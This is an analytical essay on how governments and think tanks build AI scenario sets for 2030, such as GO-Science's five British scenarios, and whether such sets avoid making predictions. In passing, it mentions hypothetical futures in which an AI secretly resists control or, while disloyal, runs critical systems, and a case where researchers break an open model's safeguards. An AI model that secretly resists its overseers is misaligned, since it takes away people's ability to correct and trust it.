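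GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, saying that this is outside the scope of the work. It says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will combine elements of them or move from one to another. The scores do exclude one another, since capability cannot be both 1 and 5 in the same year, but the themes can mix. For example, Britain could have the hesitant employers of Slow Burn and the constant cyberattacks of Open Frontier. One scenario could also lead to another. In its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy, GO-Science mentions that fully automated AI research could bring sudden breakthroughs, which would turn that world into something like Take-Off.

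Each scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. A 5 for security still leaves some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

GO-Science lists several limitations. The six dimensions do not directly cover social effects such as loneliness or job quality, which appear only in the narratives. Shortages of energy, data or computing power might hold AI back in more futures than the narratives suggest. Public trust could determine how much people use AI, particularly if distrust led the government to intervene, which the scenarios exclude. Some of the evidence about AI capability comes from tests on software tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

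The most important limitation for users is the assumption that more capable AI leads to more adoption. Scenarios that score 3 or 5 for capability score 4 or 5 for adoption. The set has no world in which AI can do almost anything but regulators, insurers and customers keep it out of most workplaces. GO-Science accepts that this could happen, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. The 2023 set included such a world, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, but it was dropped in the merger. A department worried about slow adoption could lower the adoption score in Take-Off, but it would then have to rework the effects on jobs, growth and tax revenue.

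### One policy, five futures

GO-Science recommends three ways to use the scenarios. Officials can work backwards from a future they want (backcasting), test a plan against shocks such as the failure of a safety check that everyone trusted, or stress-test a policy against all five scenarios. In a stress test, a team asks what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now.

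Suppose a department plans to fund a one-year course for anyone who loses an office job to AI. The course teaches people to manage and check AI systems, and taxes on wages pay for it. The department will count the scheme as a success if most graduates find work at close to their old pay.

| Scenario | What graduates face | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few people lose their jobs, but few new posts in running or auditing AI appear either | Small and cheap, but many graduates take a pay cut |
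| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers, who mostly find other work for less money | High demand for places, and the pay target fails |
| Augmented Growth | Jobs in AI oversight multiply and real wages rise | Succeeds, though employers might have paid for the training anyway |
| Transformation Economy | Only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, and AI agents do most of what the courses teach | Fails, and runs short of money because revenue from wages falls |
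| Take-Off | Again only half find new work, and the remaining overseers approve decisions they barely understand | Fails, and may make weak oversight look sound |

The scheme works as designed only in Augmented Growth. Nobody has said how likely each scenario is, so this does not mean the scheme has a one-in-five chance of success. The comparison is useful mainly for the changes it suggests. In all five worlds, jobs that need physical presence or human contact hold up better than office work, so the department could add courses in care and construction straight away. Many of those jobs pay less, so it should probably drop the pay target and fund the scheme from something other than wages. It could also monitor the hiring of school-leavers and new graduates. Entry-level recruitment collapses across many sectors only in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so a collapse would be a reason to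 move money out of the office courses.

A large enough policy also changes the scenario. In Transformation Economy, people without wages spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought. If the scheme paid several hundred thousand students a living allowance, some of that spending would return. The department would therefore have to revise the scenario to include the policy and run the test again. A team in a hurry may well skip this laborious step.

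### Who has used them

GO-Science writes that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. The only use it describes at length is by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the newer set. The department took advanced AI as given and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. It therefore used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. Officials compared the scenarios' effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, coded the anonymous transcripts by theme, and revised the scenarios in response.

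This probably produced a more detailed picture than the general set could, but it removed both scenarios in which progress slows. A hospital that stopped hiring administrators because it expected capable AI agents would be in the most trouble in those two scenarios.

Other governments have held similar exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted with a research institute. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the British or the Canadian work. GO-Science explains how the health department adapted the scenarios but not whether any decision changed as a result. To find out, someone would need to record what officials planned before the exercise and compare it with what they did afterwards.

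### Five stories with two endings each

GO-Science describes 2030 in detail but gives only a few events on the way there, such as a fall in the share prices of AI companies in 2028. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, put most of their effort into the pathways. Their five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, start in mid-2025 and proceed in dated episodes. Each then splits into two endings:

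- Plateau: A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem
- Big AI: The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail
- Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause
- Arms Race: Hot War or Multipolar World
- Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control

In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the outcome depends on one training run. By late 2026 progress has stalled for lack of good data and investment. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run five times larger than any before it. In A Bright Winter the result disappoints, AI shares crash, and people gradually get used to cheap and fairly modest tools. In Decentralised Mayhem the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. By December 2027 a group of researchers has broken the safeguards, and criminals use the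 uncensored versions for automated hacking. The United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large models in 2028, after copies have already spread widely.

An official reading this can see that a ban would have had to come before the rival's release. Open Frontier, the nearest British equivalent, has the same cyberattacks but no such decision point. But governments act freely in the Centre's stories, so anyone who wanted to stress-test a ban on open models in Decentralised Mayhem would first have to remove the ban already there.

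The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged fairly independent causes, including automated AI research, powerful open models and an international safety agreement. Each of the nine either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of factors to remove inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant combinations, then grouped the rest into about ten types. Twenty experts then commented on the draft scenarios. The Arms Race scenario, for example, originally led to war. Some experts thought the rival powers might avoid open conflict and stay divided for years, so the team wrote an ending for each view.

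The Centre dropped 16 factors, including job loss, which it judged to depend largely on how autonomous AI is. GO-Science gave job loss its own dimension. Leaving out factors that depend largely on others helps to avoid counting the same cause twice. But it also means that two worlds with equally capable agents could have identical values on all nine factors even if only one had full employment.

The teams also disagreed about what is plausible. The Centre ruled out scenarios in which the American and Chinese governments escalate an AI race without automated AI research, because it thought slower progress would not make AI a top security priority. Of the 512 combinations, 128 include both conditions. GO-Science kept a fairly similar scenario, Open Frontier, in which AI does not fully automate its own development, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and conflict in East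 Asia disrupts the supply of chips.

The Centre left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because it considered them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. This seems a mistake, because a minister deciding whether to restrict open models needs to know what would be lost if the models turned out to be harmless, and powerful open models appear in this set only where they do great damage.

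Readers see little of this process. The published map of the scenarios has only two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Özcan and colleagues say that these axes are "not precisely defined" and that the scenarios' positions on the map are approximate.

### A grid of goals

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, chose a much simpler design for its scenarios on the global governance of AI. It drew a two-by-two grid with "safety and responsibility" on one axis and "inclusion and access" on the other. The world's institutions achieve both goals in the ideal scenario and neither in the worst case. In each of the other two, they pursue one goal at the expense of the other.

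The four scenarios structured a meeting that Canada and Greece co-chaired on 15 and 16 October 2024. OECD (2024) lists non-member countries, business representatives and trade unions among the participants in the first part. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. OECD members then met on their own to consider what the scenarios implied for the organisation.

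GO-Science leaves its own government's policy out of its scenarios, but the axes of the OECD grid measure policy. This makes the grid a poor tool for stress tests. A diplomat can't use it to check how a treaty on access would fare in the world with good access, because such a treaty would be part of the reason that world exists. The grid also shares a weakness of the SRI matrix, since one corner is good by definition. It doesn't show whether the world can reach that corner, which would be difficult if the safest systems were those that only a few people were allowed to use. The grid seems better suited to a negotiation, where delegates can use the two middling worlds to say which goal they would give up first.

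A later OECD set varies only what AI can do, not how it is governed. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI in each future against nine human abilities, from language to physical manipulation. They also give reasons for and against the plausibility of the stalled future, which other scenario writers could usefully do too.

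Judgements of plausibility can quickly go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, estimated that if progress stalled, AI in 2030 would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take an expert about four hours. Their paper came out in February 2026, and GO-Science cites a figure of 12 hours for that month. The British set has no scenario in which progress stalls, because even its lowest capability score is above the 2026 level.

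These sets are also less independent than they look. Hobbs advised GO-Science on the 2026 scenarios and contributed to the Centre's. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the four futures informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers had commented on drafts of the futures. If the same future is presented as plausible in several sets, that may be because a fairly small group of people discussed it with one another.

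### How close they come to ideal types

The British scenarios exaggerate much less than ideal types, which do not have to be possible by 2030. Of the scenarios' 30 scores, 14 are a 1 or a 5, the ends of the scales, and GO-Science had already limited those scales to what seemed plausible. Take-Off comes closest to a pure type, with four of its six scores at an end of the scale. Even in Take-Off, half of the people whom AI replaces find other work, and the public can use systems that are only about six months behind the best.

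The Centre for Future Generations started from yes-or-no factors, which allow no intermediate values, but then merged similar combinations and revised the stories until experts found them credible. The corners of the OECD grid are closer to pure extremes, though one of them is also an ideal in the everyday sense of a desirable future.

Plausible scenarios help officials because colleagues are less likely to dismiss the exercise, but they also test policies less severely. The retraining scheme fails in Take-Off, but since some people still find jobs, the department can conclude that it only needs better courses. In a pure type where no employer wants human labour, no course leads to a job, and the department would have to decide whether it had wanted people to have work or just an income. GO-Science encourages departments to write their own versions of its scenarios, so a team could add such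 a world for an afternoon's exercise, as long as nobody later mistook it for a sixth plausible future.

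## Can a scenario set avoid making predictions?

GO-Science lists "not predictions" among the principles behind its 2026 scenarios, and most other sets carry a similar disclaimer. The disclaimer is fair for the individual worlds, since no official expects the Britain of 2030 to match Slow Burn in every detail. But a team also has to decide which dimensions to use, where each scale ends, which combinations to throw out and when it has enough worlds. These decisions usually depend on beliefs about what will happen, and those beliefs can be wrong.

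### Why nobody would forecast a pure type

The best defence of the disclaimer builds on Drysdale's reading of Weber, in which an ideal type is a concept and not, by itself, an assertion. If a scenario describes a world in which one firm owns all AI computing power, and forty firms own it in 2045, the description has not turned out false, just as a wheel that isn't round doesn't refute the definition of a circle. People might still find the type useless, perhaps because ownership made little difference to anything they cared about. Thomas Burger's rival view, that such a concept amounts to a set of judgements about facts, is harder to apply when the author has openly invented the world.

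Arithmetic supports the defence. If a world has six independent features, each with a probability of 0.2, the chance of getting all six is 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or 1 in 15,625. The British scenarios have a similar structure, with six dimensions scored from 1 to 5. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of scores, of which GO-Science describes five, so any one of its scenarios is very unlikely to match 2030 on every dimension.

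The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent, but scenario makers look for features that support one another. If the first feature has a probability of 0.2, but each of the other five has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or about 12 per cent. A world that has passed a good consistency check may therefore be far more likely than it would be if its features were independent.

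A forecaster who says 20 degrees has done well if the temperature reaches 20.3, and a scenario can be close in the same way. Of the 15,625 possible sets of scores, 324, or about one in 48, are within one point of Augmented Growth on every dimension. The arithmetic is a good reason not to forecast an exact set of scores, but someone who presents Augmented Growth as plausible may still be telling readers roughly what 2030 could be like.

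### Choosing the dimensions

GO-Science chose its six dimensions as the factors that will most influence the future of AI and are still highly uncertain, so the list is itself a forecast about causes. That forecast would be partly wrong if public trust, which is not on the list, turned out to decide how widely people use AI, which GO-Science accepts could happen. It would also be partly wrong if cooperation between governments, which is on the list, turned out to make little difference.

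The glossary adds that the dimensions should be independent, but an annex describes how they are likely to interact. For example, higher capability would probably come with more corporate control over access, weaker security and less cooperation between countries. These are claims about how the world works, and they suggest that the dimensions are not independent.

A team can avoid forecasting causes by choosing the traits it compares for a different reason. Weber's researcher selects traits because they matter to the inquiry. An employment ministry can likewise compare worlds by their jobs because jobs are its responsibility, without claiming anything about what will drive events. But the ministry then can't use its list of traits to decide which trends to watch, which is one of the uses GO-Science recommends for its scenarios.

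### Where the scales end

The ends of a scale are a more direct prediction. GO-Science treats 1 and 5 as the limits of what is plausible for 2030, which implies that the real 2030 will fall between them. It does say that they are not absolute minima or maxima, and that users should interpret them relative to the present and the time horizon. But a team that leaves out worse or better outcomes because they seem implausible has still made a judgement about what will happen.

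On 15 June 2026, GO-Science published a description of the lowest level of AI capability. At this level, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones and isn't fully reliable. It supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", and it can't learn continuously after release.

Mathematics is a good place to test this limit because a computer can check a proof. If an AI system proved a famous conjecture with no human input, it would have made a breakthrough by itself, an ability that GO-Science puts above the bottom of its scale for 2030.

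The case would be weaker if mathematicians had supplied the main idea and left the details to AI, so anyone judging the limit would need to know what the mathematicians and the AI each contributed.

Even if AI found a proof alone, it would not have passed the level as a whole, because a proof is little evidence of whether AI can manage a long, vaguely defined project or keep learning after release. Even at the lowest level, GO-Science also expects AI to outperform experts in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer, and its glossary includes parts of mathematics among these. GO-Science names mathematics as an example only from level 3, but it introduces the level 1 examples with "such as", so they don't exclude mathematics. The clause about breakthroughs would be wrong for mathematics, but not necessarily for fields such as medicine, where someone has to run a trial.

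Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, and in both, AI in 2030 remains limited at producing novel insights. If that proved wrong, an editor could correct it in a sentence or two without changing much of the material on jobs or security. GO-Science could also move the whole scale up, since it defines the scores relative to the present. But that would change the meaning of level 1, so a department that had tested a plan against level 1 in June would have to test it again.

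The upper end of a range can fail in the same way. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a range of sea-level projections that understated how far the sea might rise, because it came entirely from climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) calls this the verificationist fallacy, which is treating a future as impossible because nobody has yet shown that it is possible.

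Exaggeration can reduce how much a scenario set has to predict about the range of outcomes. Pure types can use extremes that nothing could exceed. For example, the share of paid work that machines do must be between 0% and 100%, so using those limits involves no prediction. GO-Science had to predict a narrower range because it wanted scenarios that officials would find believable for 2030.

### Throwing out the implausible

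For its 2023 set, GO-Science removed combinations that were "implausible or incoherent". Only a judgement of implausibility involves a forecast. In the earlier example, the panel excludes the combination of slow AI progress and replaced labour because it doubts that the two will occur together by 2045. It is therefore predicting that they won't, whatever happens on the other dimensions.

Betz describes a related mistake, the "ignoring surprise" fallacy, in which people conclude that something can't happen because they have refuted every way they could think of that it might. His example is the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The reviewers argued that no consistent physical account allowed the machine to create a stable black hole that would swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that there could be an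 account nobody has yet proposed. Panels that discuss AI are in a much weaker position than the physicists because they have no comparable theory. If a panel can think of only two ways for slow progress to put most people out of work, and rejects both, it still hasn't shown that this can't happen.

A team could avoid forecasting by removing only the combinations that contradict themselves and choosing among the rest for variety or interest. It would have to tell readers that it left worlds out because it had room for only five, not because they were implausible. This is easy to do, and it is more honest about what usually happens in a workshop. However, officials may want assurance that they can safely ignore the missing worlds, and the team could not give it.

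### Covering what matters

Officials often treat a handful of scenarios as if they covered everything that could happen. Germany's Federal Network Agency, for example, told electricity grid planners to work with four scenarios, two of them extreme, that were meant to cover the full range of probable developments. Betz calls this the reduction to extremes fallacy. A policy with acceptable results in all four scenarios could still have unacceptable results in others, because a few scenarios can't represent the full range of possibilities when many factors vary. Extreme starting conditions also don't necessarily produce the most extreme results.

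Suppose we count a future as covered if its scores are within one point of a British scenario's on all six dimensions. The five scenarios then cover 1,220 of the 15,625 possible sets of scores, or about 8 per cent. This doesn't mean there is a 92 per cent chance of something else, since many of the other combinations may be incoherent or very unlikely. But anyone who claims that the five scenarios cover what matters has to justify that claim with a belief about the future.

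GO-Science says that its scenarios are not exhaustive, but it is less consistent about how they relate to what will happen. The future "may involve elements from all scenarios" in the foreword, "will include elements from each scenario" in the executive summary, and is "likely to combine elements of several" in a later chapter. Taken literally, the executive summary's version means that something from Take-Off will come true. But Take-Off includes young people who prefer AI companions to human friends as well as an AI system that secretly resists control, so if any detail counts as an element, the claim could hardly be wrong and tells us almost nothing.

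Makers of a scenario set can learn from failures without claiming coverage. If a retraining scheme collapses in Transformation Economy, the department has found a weakness, even if the set leaves out many other worlds. But when a scheme succeeds in all five scenarios, the department can call it robust only if it believes that the untested worlds are less dangerous or won't happen. GO-Science recommends stress tests for identifying robust policies as well as for improving weak ones, and the first use requires some claim to coverage.

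### What "will" happen and what is "expected"

The key findings in the 2026 document are more openly predictive than the scenarios. GO-Science tells readers not to interpret them as predictions, describing them as recurring patterns and "underlying structural features". The wording makes this difficult:

| Key finding | How it fits the five scenarios | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities "will continue to increase" | True in all five | A forecast already built into the scale, whose lowest level is above that of mid-2026 |
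| The frontier market is "expected to remain highly concentrated" | Clearly true in two, false in Open Frontier | A forecast based on evidence from outside the scenarios |
| AI is "expected to become the main source" of Britain's continued productivity growth | Doubtful in Slow Burn, where AI adds very little to growth | A forecast |
| AI "could cause significant labour displacement by 2030" | True in Transformation Economy and Take-Off | A claim about what is possible |

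GO-Science decided at the start that AI would improve in all five scenarios, so the finding about capability can't have come from comparing them. Their agreement provides no more evidence for that assumption than a single scenario would. The forecast is still reasonable, and by December 2026 AI had already improved a good deal.

The finding about concentration is harder to reconcile with GO-Science's decision not to estimate how likely its scenarios are. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Expecting concentration therefore means expecting that this part of Open Frontier won't happen, which is a partial judgement of how likely that scenario is.

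GO-Science could solve most of this by rewriting its findings. It could report that the frontier is highly concentrated in two of its scenarios and open in a third, then give its forecast separately with the evidence for it. Some of that evidence is already in the document, which notes that a few companies already dominate the frontier and that the cost of training is rising. Ministers would probably prefer to have both the scenario findings and the forecast, and they could then see which statements might turn out wrong.

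### Possible, plausible and probable

Philosophers disagree about whether saying only that something *could* happen is a prediction. Betz thinks it is. In his view, we make a prediction when we say that an outcome is possible, that a list contains all possible outcomes, or that one outcome is more plausible than another. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty we can say what will happen, under risk we can say how likely each outcome is, and under uncertainty we can say only what is possible. Betz calls this last kind possibilistic prediction. On this view, GO-Science makes predictions of the most cautious kind when it presents five futures as plausible.

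*Varieties of Possibility* (Betz 2009) describes a dilemma in possibilistic prediction between two rules. Modal inductivism accepts only futures that someone has shown to be possible, so it risks leaving out the melting ice sheets. Modal falsificationism accepts every future that nobody has ruled out, which may be far too many to plan for. Betz's solution is to report different kinds of possibility separately. A scenario team could do this by marking which worlds it has shown to be consistent with current knowledge and which have merely not been ruled out. Take-Off, in which a secretly disloyal AI is in charge of critical systems by 2030, would probably belong in the second group.

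Much of the debate about Betz's approach concerns climate models. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that reporting only possibilities understates what we know. Climate models from as early as the 1970s have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. Someone who starts with no opinion about that relationship should therefore become more confident in values near the models' results, but a strict possibilist can't say so. Dethier accepts that probabilities may overstate our knowledge, but argues that we have to compare the two errors case by case.

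Katzav replies in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that we often can't tell what a model's successes imply about its other predictions, because the model itself is our main tool for working that out. This goes beyond the problem Dethier assumes, which is simply that the models are idealised. For example, climate models from around 2010 could simulate the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century only when given about ten times the fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused such collapses in the past. The models' success with average temperatures did not show how far to trust them about the currents.

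Both arguments apply to AI. According to figures that GO-Science cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Treating a sudden halt and continued growth as two bare possibilities would throw away that information, as Dethier says. But Katzav's worry applies when someone uses the same figures to predict how many accountants will lose their jobs, because nobody has a tested way of deriving job losses from task lengths. Possibilistic language is probably too cautious for the near future of software and about right for most of the other content of a scenario.

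"Plausible" is harder to define. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, says that people who work on the future use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and argues that distinguishing them carefully would make the purpose of their work clearer. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) finds no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), which tests a set of criteria on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, proposes that a plausible scenario has enough evidence behind it to count as "occurrable", which makes plausibility a claim about what can happen.

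Calling a scenario plausible may also imply that its probability is above some minimum. If a team learned from a source it trusted completely that one of its plausible scenarios had a one-in-a-billion chance, most teams would presumably stop calling it plausible, unless the consequences were so terrible that it deserved attention anyway. If so, calling it plausible already included a rough judgement of likelihood. Someone who agrees with van der Helm can reply that a minimum is not an estimate, since we can be confident that a future is not absurdly unlikely without knowing whether its chance is 2 per cent or 40. This seems right, but saying that a scenario's probability is above a minimum is still a prediction, though a weak one.

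Some practitioners present plausible scenarios as an alternative to prediction. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, for instance, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues advise companies to develop several plausible scenarios and get better at coping with uncertainty. But in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) reject the choice between plausibility and probability that has divided schools of scenario planning, and want methods that combine the two in various ways. One objection is that once a team mixes them, readers can't tell whether "plausible" means "quite likely" or merely "worth thinking about". The team could label each statement, but it would then need the kind of distinctions that van der Helm asked for, so Ramírez and Selin's position is closer to van der Helm's than it seems.

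The German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald treats pictures of the future as statements that people make in the present, using present knowledge and for present purposes, so we can examine them without waiting to see what happens. Schulz-Schaeffer (2012), in *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation in Technology Development and Technology Assessment*, describes the method Grunwald calls vision assessment, which examines how a vision of technology influences decisions, such as which research gets money, and whether society should welcome that influence. A vision can have such effects even if it is inaccurate. One of Schulz-Schaeffer's examples is a story that the computer scientist Mark Weiser published in 1991 about a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock offers her coffee and whose garage-door manual beeps until she finds it. Weiser's article became the founding text of "ubiquitous computing",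 a field that later attracted a great deal of research money.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, takes a similar view of expert surveys, which he considers better evidence of what people believe now than of what AI will do. The objection to Grunwald is that a weather forecast is also made in the present, but it is about the future, and a forecast of a dry day is wrong if it rains. Grunwald could grant this and reply that, for a future decades away, the quality of the present reasons is all that anyone can check in time for it to be useful. That is a good argument for examining those reasons closely, but it doesn't excuse the makers of a scenario set if something they ruled out happens.

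### What the makers can and can't disown

Makers can consistently present a scenario set without claiming that any of its worlds will arrive, and makers of pure types can do so without even claiming that their worlds are possible. But they are still committed to whatever they ruled out to get from thousands of worlds to five. One event is enough to refute a claim that something won't happen, while a claim that something could happen is much harder to refute. For example, if a few firms still control frontier AI in 2030, that won't show that Open Frontier was impossible in 2026.

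Scenario authors are also responsible for the reasoning inside each world. In Transformation Economy, GO-Science can stipulate that AI replaces large numbers of office workers. But when it adds that their lost spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought, it is making a conditional forecast, a claim about what would follow if AI did replace those workers. An economist can dispute that claim today, even if the replacement never happens. Calling the scenario an ideal type doesn't protect the claim from challenge unless GO-Science stipulates the loss of growth too, rather than presenting it as a consequence.

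How far the makers of a scenario set can avoid making predictions therefore depends on how they want people to use it. A group that only needs a shared vocabulary for an argument can stipulate all its scenarios without predicting anything. But a department that wants to call its training scheme robust has to believe that the scenarios it left out are unlikely or would not harm the scheme. Users can also add their own forecasts, as Britain's health department did when it assumed advanced AI and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows.

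In its next edition, GO-Science could replace "not predictions" with a more exact statement that it doesn't expect any of the five worlds to come about as described, but does expect AI in 2030 to be more capable than it is now and the frontier to stay concentrated. It could also list the combinations it rejected as implausible and explain why, so that officials would know which events should make them stop using the set.

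## Should end states be given probabilities?

GO-Science's refusal to say how likely its AI scenarios are has a precedent in climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change released 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without giving probabilities for any of them. In a passage reprinted in the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, the panel called its scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and argued that people understand social systems too poorly to predict them.

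The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that the people who had built the climate scenarios should say how likely each one was. Someone planning a sea wall needs to know whether four degrees of warming is very unlikely or as likely as not. If the scenario builders didn't say, he warned, users would assign their own probabilities with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated observation, whereas history happens only once and emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They concluded that a probability for a social future would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

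Their reply works best when the reader is one of the people choosing. A government that reads of a 70 per cent chance of high emissions may treat its own climate policy as already settled. The reply works less well for a Dutch engineer, who can't choose how much coal China burns but still has to design for some future climate. It also matters little that history runs only once. Forecasters give probabilities for elections and wars, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether the events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time.

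### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers adopted a new set of four pathways and named each after the extra heating it would produce in 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, stands for 8.5 watts per square metre. It was the only one without a target for limiting emissions, so it was the natural choice for researchers comparing a world with climate policy to one without it. Many papers and news reports called it "business as usual". RCP8.5 came from the top of the range of no-policy futures and was meant to show how bad things could get, but the label suggests that it is what to expect if nobody does anything.

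Two climate scientists, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, criticized the "business as usual" label in *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, possibly more coal than anyone could mine, and asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the likeliest one. This is more or less what Schneider had feared. RCP8.5 came without a probability, and users implied a high one by calling it "business as usual". A low probability published with the pathway in 2011 would have made that label much harder to use. But coal use was growing fast at the time, and experts might well have chosen a number that was too high.

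In April 2026 the team that prepares scenarios for the next round of climate models, CMIP7, published a new set of seven. In the highest, governments roll back their existing climate policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that this would lead to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6 to 4.9°C for the highest scenarios of the three previous generations. The team says that the old high emissions "have become implausible" because of climate policy, recent emissions and cheaper renewable energy. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* adds that emissions in recent years have mostly followed the middle-of-the-road scenario.

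Other changes in the set make the old misreading harder. The scenarios now have names like "high" and "medium", and none of them assumes a world without climate policy. The makers also warn that the medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, is not a "most likely" one. They still give no probabilities, saying only that all seven scenarios are plausible and that the future could fall outside their range.

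Dropping the old worst-case scenario caused a political row. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes the US president's claim that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, dismissed such reactions and described the new set as an ordinary update. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C difference in warming between the old worst case and today's policies; the rest exists because the old scenario was never particularly likely.

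That seems a fair account, but nobody can check the president's charge or the scientists' defence against a record, because RCP8.5's makers never gave it a probability. If they had published a figure of 5 per cent, they could now show that they hadn't expected the scenario, whereas with 60 per cent they would have to explain an error.

The new set has the same weakness. The simplest way for users to supply their own probabilities is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Five of the seven bring net carbon dioxide emissions to zero or below by 2100, so a user who did this would put the chance of that outcome at 71 per cent. The seven median warming figures average 2.3°C, well below the 2.9°C of the medium scenario. Both results depend on how many ambitious scenarios the makers wanted climate models to run, which has little to do with what governments will do.

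Climate researchers give probabilities for how the climate would respond to a given scenario. For the medium scenario, Hausfather gives a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, with a 5 per cent chance of less and a 5 per cent chance of more. Readers can see how likely a given amount of warming is if the scenario happens, but not how likely the scenario is. Most AI scenario sets don't give probabilities for either the scenarios or the outcomes within them.

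### Asking which scenario fits best

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, does collect probabilities for AI scenarios. It wrote three for the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** it handles almost all software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
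- **Rapid:** it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put these scenarios to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting) and 401 members of the public. Respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match for 2030, and their probabilities had to sum to one. The averages were fairly close:

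| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but that can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend a working day on the survey.

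Asking for the best match ensures that one of the three scenarios always qualifies, however odd the future turns out to be. When the institute used the same scenarios in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario contains a great deal of progress, that respondents could not choose "none", and that the wording might raise their estimates. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. Covering every possibility separately would have required far more scenarios and tired the respondents. Murphy also mentioned that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

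With Murphy's answer, the probabilities are valid but still not very informative, because "slow" includes a complete halt and "rapid" includes everything up to superintelligence. Mixed futures are also hard to classify. If by 2030 AI does research better than any human team but household robots still drop plates, panelists will have to weigh the research ability against the robots' failures, and they may weigh them differently.

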